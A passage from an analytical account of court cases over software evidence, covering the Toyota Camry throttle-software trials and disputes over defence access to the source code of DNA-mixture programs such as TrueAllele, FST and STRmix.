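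Barr's best-known finding concerned the stack, the memory that holds a program's temporary working data. Each function (a named piece of the program) puts its data on the stack when it starts and removes them when it finishes. If one function calls a second and the second calls a third, the stack holds data for all three, so programmers have to work out the most space it could need and reserve that much. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. Toyota told NASA that the worst case would fill 41 per cent of it. Barr's team calculated 94 per cent, which left fewer than 250 bytes to spare. Toyota's engineers had ignored about 350 functions, missed calls that the program makes indirectly, and left out the space that the operating system needs when it switches between tasks.

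Barr's figure of 94 per cent stack use left out recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and adds to the stack each time. The Camry's code used recursion, which the motor industry's coding rules forbid. The operating system's records were stored just past the end of the stack, so an overflow could corrupt the list of live tasks. NASA had worried about recursion without knowing how little stack space was left. Barr therefore had good grounds for calling an overflow possible, though his slides do not show one happening in a running car.

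Both experts also criticized the quality of the code. Koopman said the function that calculated the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and scored 146 on a standard measure of complexity, on which engineers consider anything above 50 untestable. More than 11,000 variables were global, so any part of the program could change them. NASA had checked the code against 35 of the industry's coding rules and found 7,134 violations, and Barr checked it against the full set and found more than 80,000.

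Like the 19,400 potential errors the drivers' firm counted in the Alcotest, these totals prove little by themselves. Most of the violations NASA counted involved programming shortcuts, not mistakes in what the code did. Koopman cited Toyota data showing one major bug for every 30 violations, but the data came from entertainment software. Such totals carried more weight in this product-liability suit than in New Jersey's Alcotest case, because the Oklahoma jury had to judge how Toyota designed the software as well as whether it gave a wrong answer. For the same reason, the jury heard about a 2007 email in which a Toyota employee wrote that fail-safe technology was not part of the engineering division's "DNA".

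### From a flipped bit to an open throttle

In normal driving, Task X recalculated the target throttle angle every eight milliseconds from the position of the accelerator pedal, and stored it. The motor task read the stored angle and moved the throttle to match. Barr described how this could go wrong:

1. A flipped bit or a software bug changes the operating system's records, and Task X stops running.
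2. The last throttle angle stays in memory. The motor task goes on reading it and holds the throttle there, whatever the driver does with the accelerator or the cruise control.
3. The main processor's five fail-safe modes do nothing, because Toyota had put all five inside Task X. Most of the code that stores fault codes was there too.
4. The watchdog does nothing either. A watchdog is a timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. In the Camry a clock routine did the resetting, and that routine went on working after Task X had died.
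5. The driver brakes. With the throttle wide open, the engine no longer supplies the vacuum that assists the brakes, and pumping the pedal uses up the reserve. In NHTSA's tests, holding a car against a wide-open throttle then took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, against 15 to 44 pounds with the vacuum intact.
6. Someone later switches the car off and on again. Task X starts normally, and the car holds no record that it ever stopped.

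Koopman criticized this design, arguing that a safeguard cannot reliably detect the failure of the component it is part of. He made a similar point about the accelerator. The Camry had two pedal sensors so that the software could compare their signals, but both passed through one input circuit on the monitor chip. A fault there could corrupt both signals in the same way, and the software would not detect the error.

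One safeguard ran outside Task X. The monitor chip ran a brake echo check, which compared the state of the brake pedal with what the main processor reported. If Task X was dead and the driver then pressed the brake, the two would not match. About a fifth of a second later the monitor would cut the throttle to idle, and about three seconds after that it would stall the engine. Toyota maintained that braking would close a frozen throttle in every instance. Barr answered that the check responded only to a change in the pedal's state. If the driver was already pressing the brake when Task X died, however lightly, the throttle stayed open until the driver released the pedal completely, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car.

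Steven Loudon, an engineer for the plaintiffs, tested this in Camrys. In one test, the cruise control was set to 68 miles an hour when Task X died. The car sped up to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In another, the driver's foot was lightly on the brake when the task died at about 45 miles an hour. The accelerator stopped working, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver fully released the brake.

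Barr used his reading of the code and tests by Loudon and by Toyota's own expert to list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. For 15 of them, no safeguard detected the failure in at least one test. The watchdog detected the death of one task. Tasks could also die together, in more than 16 million combinations (2²⁴), each of which could begin at any moment of a journey, so nobody could test them all. Koopman estimated Toyota's own testing at perhaps one or two hours per vehicle built, while the cars would run thousands of times longer on the road.

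Loudon's tests are good evidence of what a Camry does once Task X has died, but they don't show how often that happens on the road.

### The trial in Oklahoma

Bookout pulled the parking brake as the car ran down the exit ramp. The right rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark and the left rear tyre a 25-foot one. The car still crossed the road at the bottom and hit the embankment.

The plaintiffs said that the software had opened the throttle or kept it open. Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout, the driver, had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and realised the mistake too late to stop. Toyota's software expert, Ashish Arora of the consulting firm Exponent, testified that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, a report for the trade publication EE Times, described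 the trial as the first, among several hundred such cases, in which a jury heard extensive testimony about the source code. Toyota's earlier wins had involved other theories or had come before the plaintiffs' experts could read the code.

Nobody could show that Task X had died in Bookout's car. Barr told the jury that he could not name the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence and Toyota had not designed the software to log its errors. Neither side had crash data, which would later play a large part in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over driver-assistance software. So Barr argued by elimination. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and no inspection had found a mechanical fault. There was testimony that Bookout was alert and braking, and another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had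 been closed. Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause.

Barr also described safer designs that Toyota could have used, which matters in states that ask whether a safer design was practicable. The monitor chip could have restarted the main processor whenever the driver braked and the throttle failed to close. The chip had enough spare memory and already received the signals it needed, so Barr put the cost per car at zero. Toyota's 2005 Prius had a better watchdog, and the software in the cheaper Corolla checked its stack while running.

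Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which Toyota "just couldn't explain". The marks are strong evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but weaker evidence of which pedal she was pressing, because the parking brake works separately on the rear wheels and a driver can apply it while pressing the accelerator by mistake. The stopping distance has the same weakness, because an open throttle lengthens a skid whether a software fault or the driver's foot opened it.

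The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate. After talking with the jurors, Esdale was convinced that they had meant to add punitive damages, but Toyota had already settled for an undisclosed sum. Toyota has never accepted that the throttle system was defective. Because the settlement ended the case, no appeal court reviewed Barr's evidence or the verdict, and no other court has to follow the verdict. The federal trials went on hold, and during 2014 Toyota began settling the hundreds of remaining cases. Koopman wrote that year that *Bookout* was the only case about the safety of the throttle software to have reached a jury.

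In March 2014 Toyota also agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a four-year federal criminal investigation. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for three years on condition that an independent reviewer examine the company's safety processes. The government accused Toyota of misleading consumers about floor mats that trapped pedals and about pedals that stuck. The case did not concern software, so the agreement does not confirm the software theory, though people sometimes cite it as confirmation. Neither the floor mat recall nor the sticking pedal recall covered Bookout's car.

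### Does Task X explain the crash?

In December 2016, *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* published a critique of Barr's theory by a software specialist who had studied his testimony and slides. The specialist had expected to find a convincing case but called the theory of causation "not credible". The specialist had not seen Toyota's source code, and several carmakers had hired the specialist's company by the time the critique was published.

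The objection depends on the brake echo check. If Bookout was driving normally when Task X died and then pressed the brake, the monitor chip would have cut the throttle to idle within a fraction of a second, and the brakes would have stopped the Camry before it ran down the ramp and across the road. So the theory works only if her foot was already on the brake when the task died and never came fully off it while she pumped the pedal.

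Another difficulty is that the stored throttle angle should have been close to idle when Task X died. A driver whose foot is on the brake has usually taken it off the accelerator, and Task X updated the angle every eight milliseconds. A throttle frozen near idle does not make a car race. For the theory to hold, either the event that killed Task X also raised the stored angle, or the task died in the brief moment after she touched the brake and before the software responded.

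Barr answered both points in his slides. Another witness, Cooper, supported the view that many drivers who pump the brakes do not fully release the pedal, and Loudon's second test showed that a partly pressed brake can defeat the check for at least half a minute. On the throttle angle, Barr said that a single event could both kill Task X and open the throttle, because memory corruption, like a ricocheting bullet, can damage several places at once. Koopman supplied the engineering principle that a fault can have arbitrarily bad effects anywhere within the part of the system that contains it. The software also had no way to detect the change because, as Barr had pointed out, it kept no mirrored copy of the angle.

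These answers make the theory possible, but it still requires several things to go wrong together, and neither expert estimated how often that would happen. The two tests that Barr charted froze a throttle that was already open, and neither showed a single corruption killing Task X and opening a closed throttle. On the other side, NASA listed drivers pressing the wrong pedal as an established cause of some of these incidents, though it could not say how many. A civil jury only has to decide which explanation is likelier, and this one had evidence that Bookout was braking and that the software was badly designed. An engineer who gave more weight to the brake echo check could reasonably have decided the other way.

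Safety engineers argued over this within days of the verdict. One wrote to a mailing list that the crash recorder showed Bookout pressing the accelerator and not the brake, which seems to conflict with NASA's statement that the 2005 Camry's recorder kept no data from before a crash. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked for the document behind the engineer's claim. He also asked how Toyota could have replied. Barr had found faults that could cause unintended acceleration, and Toyota could hardly prove that they had not been triggered on the day of the crash. Ladkin added that only Barr's expert evidence was public at the time, which is a reason for caution about every later account of the trial.

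### Inferring a defect that nobody can name

Under the malfunction doctrine, which many American states accept in some form, a jury may infer that a product was defective from the way it failed. The plaintiff has to show that the product did something such products ordinarily do only when defective, and has to rule out other likely causes, such as misuse, but does not have to identify the broken part or the faulty line of code. Courts first developed the rule for accidents that destroy the evidence, and a software fault that leaves no trace raises much the same difficulty.

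James Selna, the federal judge in California handling the pooled Toyota cases, applied this kind of reasoning in the same month as the Oklahoma verdict. The case concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that she had stopped at a stop sign outside a school and taken her foot off the brake, and that the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and struck a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She died in 2012, and her estate continued the suit.

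The car had started from rest, and a throttle frozen at idle would not have sent it across a school yard, so the estate's experts needed to find a fault that would open the throttle. In May 2013 they found a candidate, which they called the full throttle bug. Under certain conditions, a routine that checked the limits of the calculated throttle angle would replace that angle with 84 degrees, or wide open. But the deadline for the main expert reports had passed in April, and Barr did not deliver his report on the bug until August. In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California excluded the report because it was too late. Selna recognised that the experts had millions of lines of code to review, but held that this did not excuse the delay.

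In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), Selna then held that what was left of the case did not fail merely because none of the experts could name a bug that had caused this crash. Georgia law, which governed the claim, does not require a plaintiff to identify a specific defect. He cited *Jarvis v. Ford*, in which a federal appeals court had let a jury find a van's cruise control defective although the expert could not say which defect had made it malfunction. Selna wrote that courts allow juries more room to rely on circumstantial evidence when a malfunction leaves no physical evidence. This was such a case, because Toyota's engine computer kept no record of software failures.

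Selna ruled that Barr could tell the jury how tasks die, how the fail-safes could miss it, and why St. John might never have lifted her foot from the brake for the fifth of a second that the check required. But Barr could not say that this had caused the crash. The experts had identified many things that could have caused it, Selna wrote, but the link to the actual collision was "too tenuous". In Oklahoma the judge let Barr give an opinion on causation. The federal jury would have had to decide whether the software caused the crash without such an opinion, based on St. John's own account and its view of Toyota's claim that she had pressed the wrong pedal.

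Selna's treatment of testing matters for any complex software. He excluded all testimony about the full throttle bug partly because the experts admitted that they could have tested it and had not, which counts against a theory under Daubert's first factor. Yet he let Koopman and others describe failures they had not reproduced, reasoning that an expert cannot fairly be blamed for "failing to test the untestable". That is sensible where there are 16 million combinations of dead tasks. Oddly, though, it means that an expert with a precise theory has more to test than one who says the system could fail in countless unpredictable ways. If a maker writes tangled code and keeps no logs, the opposing experts may therefore have less to prove. That seems fair to the injured person, who had no say in either choice, but it makes weak theories harder to keep out. Selna was also applying Rule 702 before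 it was amended in 2023 to make judges stricter about how far an expert's conclusions go.

He dismissed the negligence and manufacturing-defect claims but sent the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial because the estate had raised "triable issues of fact", according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013). Georgia courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, so evidence that Toyota had ignored voluntary coding standards, or could have fitted a better brake override, was relevant even if nobody could tie it to the moment of the crash. The trial was due in November 2013 but was put on hold with the other cases after the Oklahoma verdict.

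*Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a Pennsylvania case about a surgical robot, shows how much a plaintiff must still prove under the doctrine. In 2005 surgeons were preparing to remove Roland Mracek's prostate with a da Vinci robot when it displayed error messages. The team could not get it working and finished the operation with other equipment. Mracek suffered lasting complications and sued the robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical. In one respect his evidence was better than that of St. John's estate, since several people had watched the machine fail. But he offered no expert report and relied on the malfunction alone. A federal judge ruled for the maker without a trial in 2009, and an appeal court agreed in 2010. The courts held that a jury would need an expert to tell whether a defect had stopped the robot, and that Mracek had produced no evidence that the breakdown, rather than the surgery,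 had caused his injuries.

St. John's estate could not name the defect either, but it had thirteen experts whom Toyota tried to exclude. Some had spent months with the source code, and Loudon had tested Camrys in which Task X had stopped running. The malfunction doctrine excused the estate from finding the bug, but Mracek still had to rule out other explanations, which for a machine as complicated as a surgical robot takes an expert who knows how it works.

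## DNA-matching software and the fight over its source code, 2009–2022

A laboratory can compare a bloodstain left by one person with a suspect's DNA without elaborate software. A gun grip or ski mask is harder because it may hold traces of several people, each too faint for an analyst to separate from the rest. By 2009 prosecutors were offering results from programs written for such samples. Much of the litigation concerned TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics of Pittsburgh. Police laboratories that licensed it received a working copy without the source code, so neither the state nor the defendant could read the code.

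### Why mixtures defeat manual comparison

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about twenty locations, called loci, where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. One person might have ten repeats at a locus and another eight, an example from Murphy's *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* (2024). Everyone has two of these variants, called alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks. A sample from one person shows one or two peaks at each locus.

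Three people can produce up to six peaks at a locus, or fewer if they share alleles, and the chart doesn't show which peaks came from the same person. The copying also creates small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. When the sample contains very little DNA, a real allele may not appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment from elsewhere may appear (drop-in). An analyst often cannot tell how many people contributed, or whether a missing peak clears the suspect.

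The older "inclusion" method dealt with this by ignoring much of the data, including the heights of the peaks. In the Pennsylvania prosecution of Kevin Foley, it gave a match figure of 13,000, while TrueAllele gave 189 billion from the same mixture. Cybergenetics attributed the whole difference to the data the older method ignored, and the makers of a rival program, STRmix (2021), quote that explanation with approval. It is plausible, since peak heights carry information. If it is right, a fourteen-million-fold difference depended on how well TrueAllele interpreted them.

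### What the software calculates

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Usually the first hypothesis is that the suspect contributed, and the second is that an unrelated person did instead.

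Suppose a sample from one person shows alleles 8 and 10 at some locus, and a suspect has the same pair. Suppose also that 10% of the alleles at this locus in the population are allele 8 and 20% are allele 10. If the suspect left the sample, the laboratory should see 8 and 10, so the probability of the evidence is 1. If an unrelated person left it, the probability is the chance that a random person has the same pair, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. (The 2 is there because either allele could have come from either parent.) The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25.

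The ratios for loci that vary independently can be multiplied together, so ten loci with a ratio of 25 each give 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion. If the program leaves out one of them, the total falls to about 3.8 trillion, which helps the suspect. But leaving out a locus could also hurt him. Suppose one of his alleles is missing from the sample at the tenth locus. The program can attribute this to drop-out, but drop-out is fairly unlikely, so it might give the locus a ratio of 0.01. The total should then be about 38 billion, but a program that leaves out the locus will report 3.8 trillion, a hundred times too much.

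In a mixture, the program also has to estimate which alleles came from which person. If two people left four different alleles in equal amounts, the first person could have any of six pairs, all equally likely. The program therefore gives the pair 8 and 10 a probability of one in six, and the ratio at that locus falls from 25 to about 4.2. Ten such loci give a combined ratio of 1.6 million instead of 95 trillion. If one person left most of the DNA, two peaks will be much taller than the others, and the program might give the right pair a probability of 0.9, which makes the ratio 22.5.

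TrueAllele estimates these probabilities using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It proposes a set of genotypes (the pairs of alleles each person might have) and the share of DNA each person left, predicts the peaks that would result, and compares them with the real ones. It repeats this many times, spending more time on combinations that fit well. It compares the result with the suspect's DNA only afterwards, which Cybergenetics offers as proof that the program is objective. This order does prevent an analyst from bending the interpretation towards a suspect, but the answer still depends on assumptions in the code about stutter, drop-out and peak heights. Because the method samples at random, two runs on the same data can also give different ratios.

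A likelihood ratio is also easy to misread. It compares the probability of the evidence under two accounts of who left the DNA. If the ratio is 1,000 and 100,000 other people could equally well have touched the gun, the chance that the suspect touched it is only about 1 per cent. Even the judges in the *Pickett* case, described below, wrongly wrote that the ratio compares "the probability of his guilt" with a presumption of innocence. The ratio doesn't measure guilt, because a person can leave DNA on a gun without firing it.

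### The argument for secrecy

In a September 2020 motion to a Virginia court, Cybergenetics explained why it kept TrueAllele's source code secret. The company said it had written the roughly 170,000 lines over two decades at a cost of millions of dollars, and that at least ten other groups had built similar software. Its patents on the technology did not reveal the code, and most of its employees did not have copies. It argued that anyone who read the code could take its engineering ideas to a competitor, and that a court could not undo the disclosure.

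The company also argued that nobody needed the code. It had published the mathematics and let opposing experts run the program over the internet for free. More than thirty-five validation studies had tested the program on DNA samples. The company said a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read the code. Defence lawyers also used TrueAllele. In 2020 Georgia's Supreme Court granted Johnny Lee Gates a new trial after the program excluded him as a contributor to DNA on a belt and a necktie used to bind a murder victim.

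Cybergenetics made one claim that went further than the mathematics allows. TrueAllele had reported a ratio of 180 quadrillion against the Virginia defendant, Clark Watson, and the company said that someone who had not contributed DNA to the sample therefore had at most a one in 180 quadrillion chance of scoring as high. That follows if the program's model of the sample is right and the code carries it out correctly. But the ratio does not include the chance of a programming error or a mislabelled tube, either of which is far more likely than one in 180 quadrillion.

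Courts had mostly accepted Cybergenetics's position that it could keep TrueAllele's source code secret. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld the use of TrueAllele and rejected Foley's complaint that outside scientists could not check it. The judges said that scientists could validate a program without its source code, and that Cybergenetics could not sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. Black-box testing can reveal many errors, so the first point is sound as far as it goes. But the second is not a reason to deny an expert access to the code under a court order, since that would not make it available to customers.

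*Foley* was about whether a jury could hear the evidence, while the trade-secret privilege applies earlier, when the defence asks to see the code. New Jersey's version, which is typical, lets the owner refuse unless secrecy would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". In January 2015 the California Court of Appeal applied such a privilege in the prosecution of Martell Chubbs, reversing a trial judge's order that had granted him access to TrueAllele's source code. The court held that Chubbs already had extensive information about the method and had not shown a particular need for the code.

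In a 2018 article, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued that the trade secret privilege has no place in criminal cases. She wrote that it grew out of disputes between businesses and treats the accused like a commercial rival. She added that it lets a company withhold evidence that may matter to someone's liberty, and that courts do not need it because a protective order can keep the material confidential.

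Cybergenetics replied to this kind of argument in the Virginia motion. Citing *Apple v. Samsung* and other civil cases, it said that protective orders sometimes fail and that courts then usually only make the offender pay legal fees. That is a real weakness, but there is also evidence on the other side. The makers of STRmix, a direct competitor, let defence experts inspect their code under a non-disclosure agreement, and New York City's laboratory still adopted STRmix.

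In 2016, a Pittsburgh judge gave another reason for refusing disclosure when she ruled against a defendant named Michael Robinson. She said that if she ordered Cybergenetics to produce the code, its founder, Mark Perlin, might decline to testify, which would seriously damage the prosecution's case. That reasoning gives witnesses more protection from scrutiny when they are hard to replace.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

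New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the source code to the defence. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who works for defendants, reviewed the code and later asked to see TrueAllele.

Adams found that FST removed a locus from the calculation, without notifying the user, when the alleles in the sample together made up more than 97 per cent of those in the population. Neither the published descriptions of FST nor its validation materials mentioned this. The programmers may have added the function after the validation study, so the New York laboratory may not have validated the version it used.

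Defence experts said that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. It would probably make little difference in most cases. If the alleles in the sample make up 97 per cent of those in the population, about 94 per cent of people have only those alleles, so the locus is weak evidence for or against most suspects. It can matter for the other 6 per cent, who have an allele that the sample lacks. For them the locus may be evidence of innocence, as in the example above, where dropping the tenth locus raised the ratio a hundredfold.

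The judge later lifted the protective order. The news organisation ProPublica published the code on the software-sharing website GitHub, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. Any programmer could then check the function instead of relying on opposing experts.

By then the medical examiner had moved to STRmix. The laboratory's chief said the old method was valid and compared the change to trading in a car for a newer one, though defence lawyers often say the laboratory withdrew FST after its flaws were exposed. The state's DNA subcommittee found no significant malfunctions. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence from a robbery, although Adams had testified about the undisclosed function. The New Jersey judges who cited FST the following year therefore went too far when they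 wrote that the review had shown it to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated".

### The STRmix coding faults

In December 2014 Queensland's public laboratory told the developers of STRmix that it had found a fault, which had been in the program since 2012. The fault affected the likelihood ratio only in rare combinations of circumstances. In March 2015 the Brisbane newspaper *The Courier-Mail* reported that sixty criminal cases were affected. The laboratory issued new statements in twenty-four of them.

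The developers disputed how lawyers later described this. According to STRmix's 2021 account, the changes were minor, every amended statement was issued before the case went to court, and no fault in the program had affected a conviction. Australian laboratories reported any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion, so some corrected statements gave the same figure as the originals. This happened in the prosecution for the murder of Joan Ryther, the case the newspaper had highlighted. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 in which the fault had occurred. These figures come from the developers, but the newspaper also reported the unchanged ratio in the Ryther case.

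STRmix's developers listed fourteen faults found after release. Users or the developers noticed three because a result looked odd, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Defence experts had inspected the code three times without detecting any fault that affected results, although some such faults were present at the time.

This is the best evidence against relying on source-code review alone, and it is also evidence against relying on validation studies. In STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developers acknowledge that they had thought the circumstances that caused the Queensland fault were unlikely and had not specifically tested for them. The fault went undetected through validation and two years of casework until a laboratory met those circumstances. Testing on known solutions had also missed the Alcotest's memory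 error, though a code reviewer caught it.

### State v. Pickett

On the night of 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd. The shooting killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away, and police found two handguns and a ski mask along the routes the two men had run.

Conventional analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The swabs from the guns were not good enough for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns and to the mask, but did not link Ferrara to any item.

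New Jersey required a hearing under the *Frye* test because no court there had yet accepted the program. Perlin testified for two days in April 2019. Pickett's lawyers then asked for the source code before cross-examining him. Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but the defence proposed different terms.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Place and supervision | Company chooses the time and place; its representative watches and a camera records | Stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
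| Notes | Pen and paper only, handed over to the company afterwards | Inspection notes, short extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Tools | No storage devices, internet or email; no running of the code | Whatever software the review needs |
| Who may review | Nobody with a commercial, research or job interest in competing software | Nobody who develops competing software or has a commercial or job interest in it |
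| Breach | Automatic $1,000,000 liability | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

Adams said he could not review the code rigorously without compiling and running it. The ban on email would also stop him from consulting a statistician or a biologist. Excluding anyone with a research interest in rival products could have ruled out some of the best-qualified people. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who supported Pickett, was running a research project that compared DNA programs (Adams and Matthews 2021, a declaration for another case).

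Cybergenetics dropped its demand for the expert's notes, and the state offered a room at the prosecutor's office for the review. But the state still insisted on the pen-and-paper rule and the million-dollar liability, and wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 of insurance. In June 2020 the trial judge refused to order disclosure, noting that the defence expert was welcome to look at the code and take notes.

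The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court overturned that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant can see the source code of new DNA software, along with its test records, bug reports and change logs, if he first shows a particular need. A judge deciding whether he has done so should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the material, including any expert evidence that supports the request;
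2. how specific the request is;
3. what means, such as a protective order, would safeguard the company's property;
4. any other relevant facts of the case.

The test does not require a defendant to explain what the code would reveal without having seen it, as the defendant in *Chubbs* had to. Pickett relied on Adams's 24-page declaration explaining which materials he needed and why, and on faults in other DNA programs. Timothy Brunner had won access to the Intoxilyzer's code in Minnesota in much the same way. A defendant without an expert would probably fail, as one recently had in a New Jersey case about ballistics software.

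The judges gave two main reasons for requiring disclosure of the code. First, TrueAllele combines several sciences, so acceptance by DNA specialists did not show that computer scientists accepted it too. Second, no independent reviewer had checked whether the code did what the published method described. The state cited thirty-six validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. Eighteen courts had refused to order disclosure of the code, but the New Jersey judges thought that many had just repeated *Foley*, creating a "house of cards".

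The judges also said that a likelihood ratio, unlike a breath reading, has no true value to check it against. They were right about the exact figure, because a laboratory cannot establish whether a ratio of a trillion should have been a billion. It can, however, mix DNA from known people and see whether the program points to someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture. The judges also overstated the difficulty of checking the figure, since STRmix's developers had found most of the program's known faults by recalculating parts of its work.

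New Jersey's attorney general attacked the ruling in the *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, filed with the state Supreme Court in March 2021. The brief's best point was that the Appellate Division had misdescribed how STRmix's errors were found. The judges had written that analysts found them after a court forced the company to reveal the code, but a laboratory had found the Queensland fault by using the program. Later in the opinion the judges acknowledged that testing came first, but they still treated STRmix as an argument for code review. The attorney general also objected that several of the eighteen courts had heard live testimony from defence experts, including Adams, and had found the validation studies more convincing. The phrase "house of cards" was therefore unfair to at least some of those courts.

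The ruling had a sound basis even without STRmix. The FST case showed that a laboratory could run a program that differed from its published description. Upturn, a campaign group, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the state had cited. Change logs can help an expert judge whether old test results still apply, even if the expert finds no new fault in the code.

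The Appellate Division left the wording of the protective order to the trial judge but gave some guidance. It had found no case that imposed automatic financial liability like the million-dollar term. The model protective order of the federal court in northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent disputes in the world, has no such term and lets experts print parts of the code. The judges thought that contempt of court and professional discipline would deter leaks. They considered the pen-and-paper rule impractical because Perlin himself had estimated that reviewing the code by eye would take more than eight years.

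According to *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings, the trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021. Three days later the state Supreme Court put the case on hold so that prosecutors could ask to appeal. The list includes rulings from as late as February 2026 but has no entry for *Pickett* after the prosecutors' request of 22 March 2021. No findings from a review of the code in Pickett's case are public.

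Lawyers began using the decision within weeks. The attorney general complained that defence counsel in a child pornography case had cited it to request source code unrelated to DNA. Courts elsewhere were less receptive. New York's highest court upheld a refusal to disclose TrueAllele's code in *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit later accepted the program's results in *United States v. Anderson*.

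### United States v. Ellis

Federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged Lafon Ellis over a handgun found in a car. TrueAllele's analysis assumed that the DNA came from four people and calculated that Ellis was 21.4 trillion times more likely to be one of them than a random African American person was. Ellis said the gun was not his.

His lawyers asked for the source code in 2020. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020) supported the request and called TrueAllele a "black box". It estimated that software has about six flaws in every thousand lines, which would mean roughly a thousand in TrueAllele. Like the totals that experts produced for the Alcotest and the Camry, this figure doesn't show how many flaws could change a result.

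Three weeks after *Pickett*, Judge Donetta Ambrose issued the first federal order to disclose TrueAllele's source code, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). In an order barely two pages long, she found that the DNA evidence was central to the case, said the New Jersey court's analysis had persuaded her, and told the parties to agree on a protective order.

Under the protective order, Cybergenetics had to hand over the source code, the outside code libraries that TrueAllele uses, its engineering documents, and records of bugs and false matches from its validation study. The company had first offered Ellis's lawyers a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. In March 2021 The Markup reported that the defence had won an electronic copy that it could run and test.

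*Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews 2022) describes two computers that the experts received. One had a working copy of TrueAllele, which they could run but not inspect. The other had the source code, which they could read but not build into a working program. Some files and many of the outside libraries were missing, and there were no build instructions. Somebody had also taken the files out of their folders and put them all together. The computer used a different operating system from the one on which Cybergenetics normally built the program.

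The defence experts wanted to run the program on Ellis's sample in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at each instruction and shows what is in memory. They could then have seen which of the 170,000 lines of code handled his data and which assumptions raised or lowered the ratio. A prosecution expert agreed that nobody could identify the relevant functions from the material supplied.

Prosecutors answered that the defence could test functions one at a time and run the working copy on public data, such as a collection of DNA mixtures from Rutgers University. They said that letting the experts build the whole program would put the company's secrets at too much risk. Matthews objected that the experts were already reading the code, so building it would reveal nothing more. She also pointed out that the experts could not confirm that the working copy came from the code they were reading,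 because programmers can change a program without changing its version number. In New Jersey, the *Chun* court had relied on printed version numbers to identify the Alcotest's firmware.

In her account of the review, Matthews neither reported a fault in TrueAllele nor confirmed that its code was sound. She advised other defence lawyers to ask for the complete build environment, a debugger and the right to bring in their own data, and to write these into the protective order before the review starts.

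## How appeal courts came to accept DNA software on its test results, 2021–2026

Corey Pickett and Lafon Ellis both won orders for TrueAllele's source code in February 2021. Most courts, however, saw no need for the defence to read a DNA program's code if scientists could test the program on mixtures made from known people's DNA and the results were good.

### Gissantaner and testability

The ruling that later courts relied on most concerned STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor. A neighbour told police that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. Officers found a pistol in his house, in a chest belonging to his roommate, and the Michigan State Police laboratory used STRmix to link him to the gun. The trial judge appointed two experts, who both thought STRmix reliable in general but disagreed about its use in this case, according to Justia's *United States v. Gissantaner*. The judge excluded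 the result because the laboratory had not properly validated the program for DNA mixtures this complex, according to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020).

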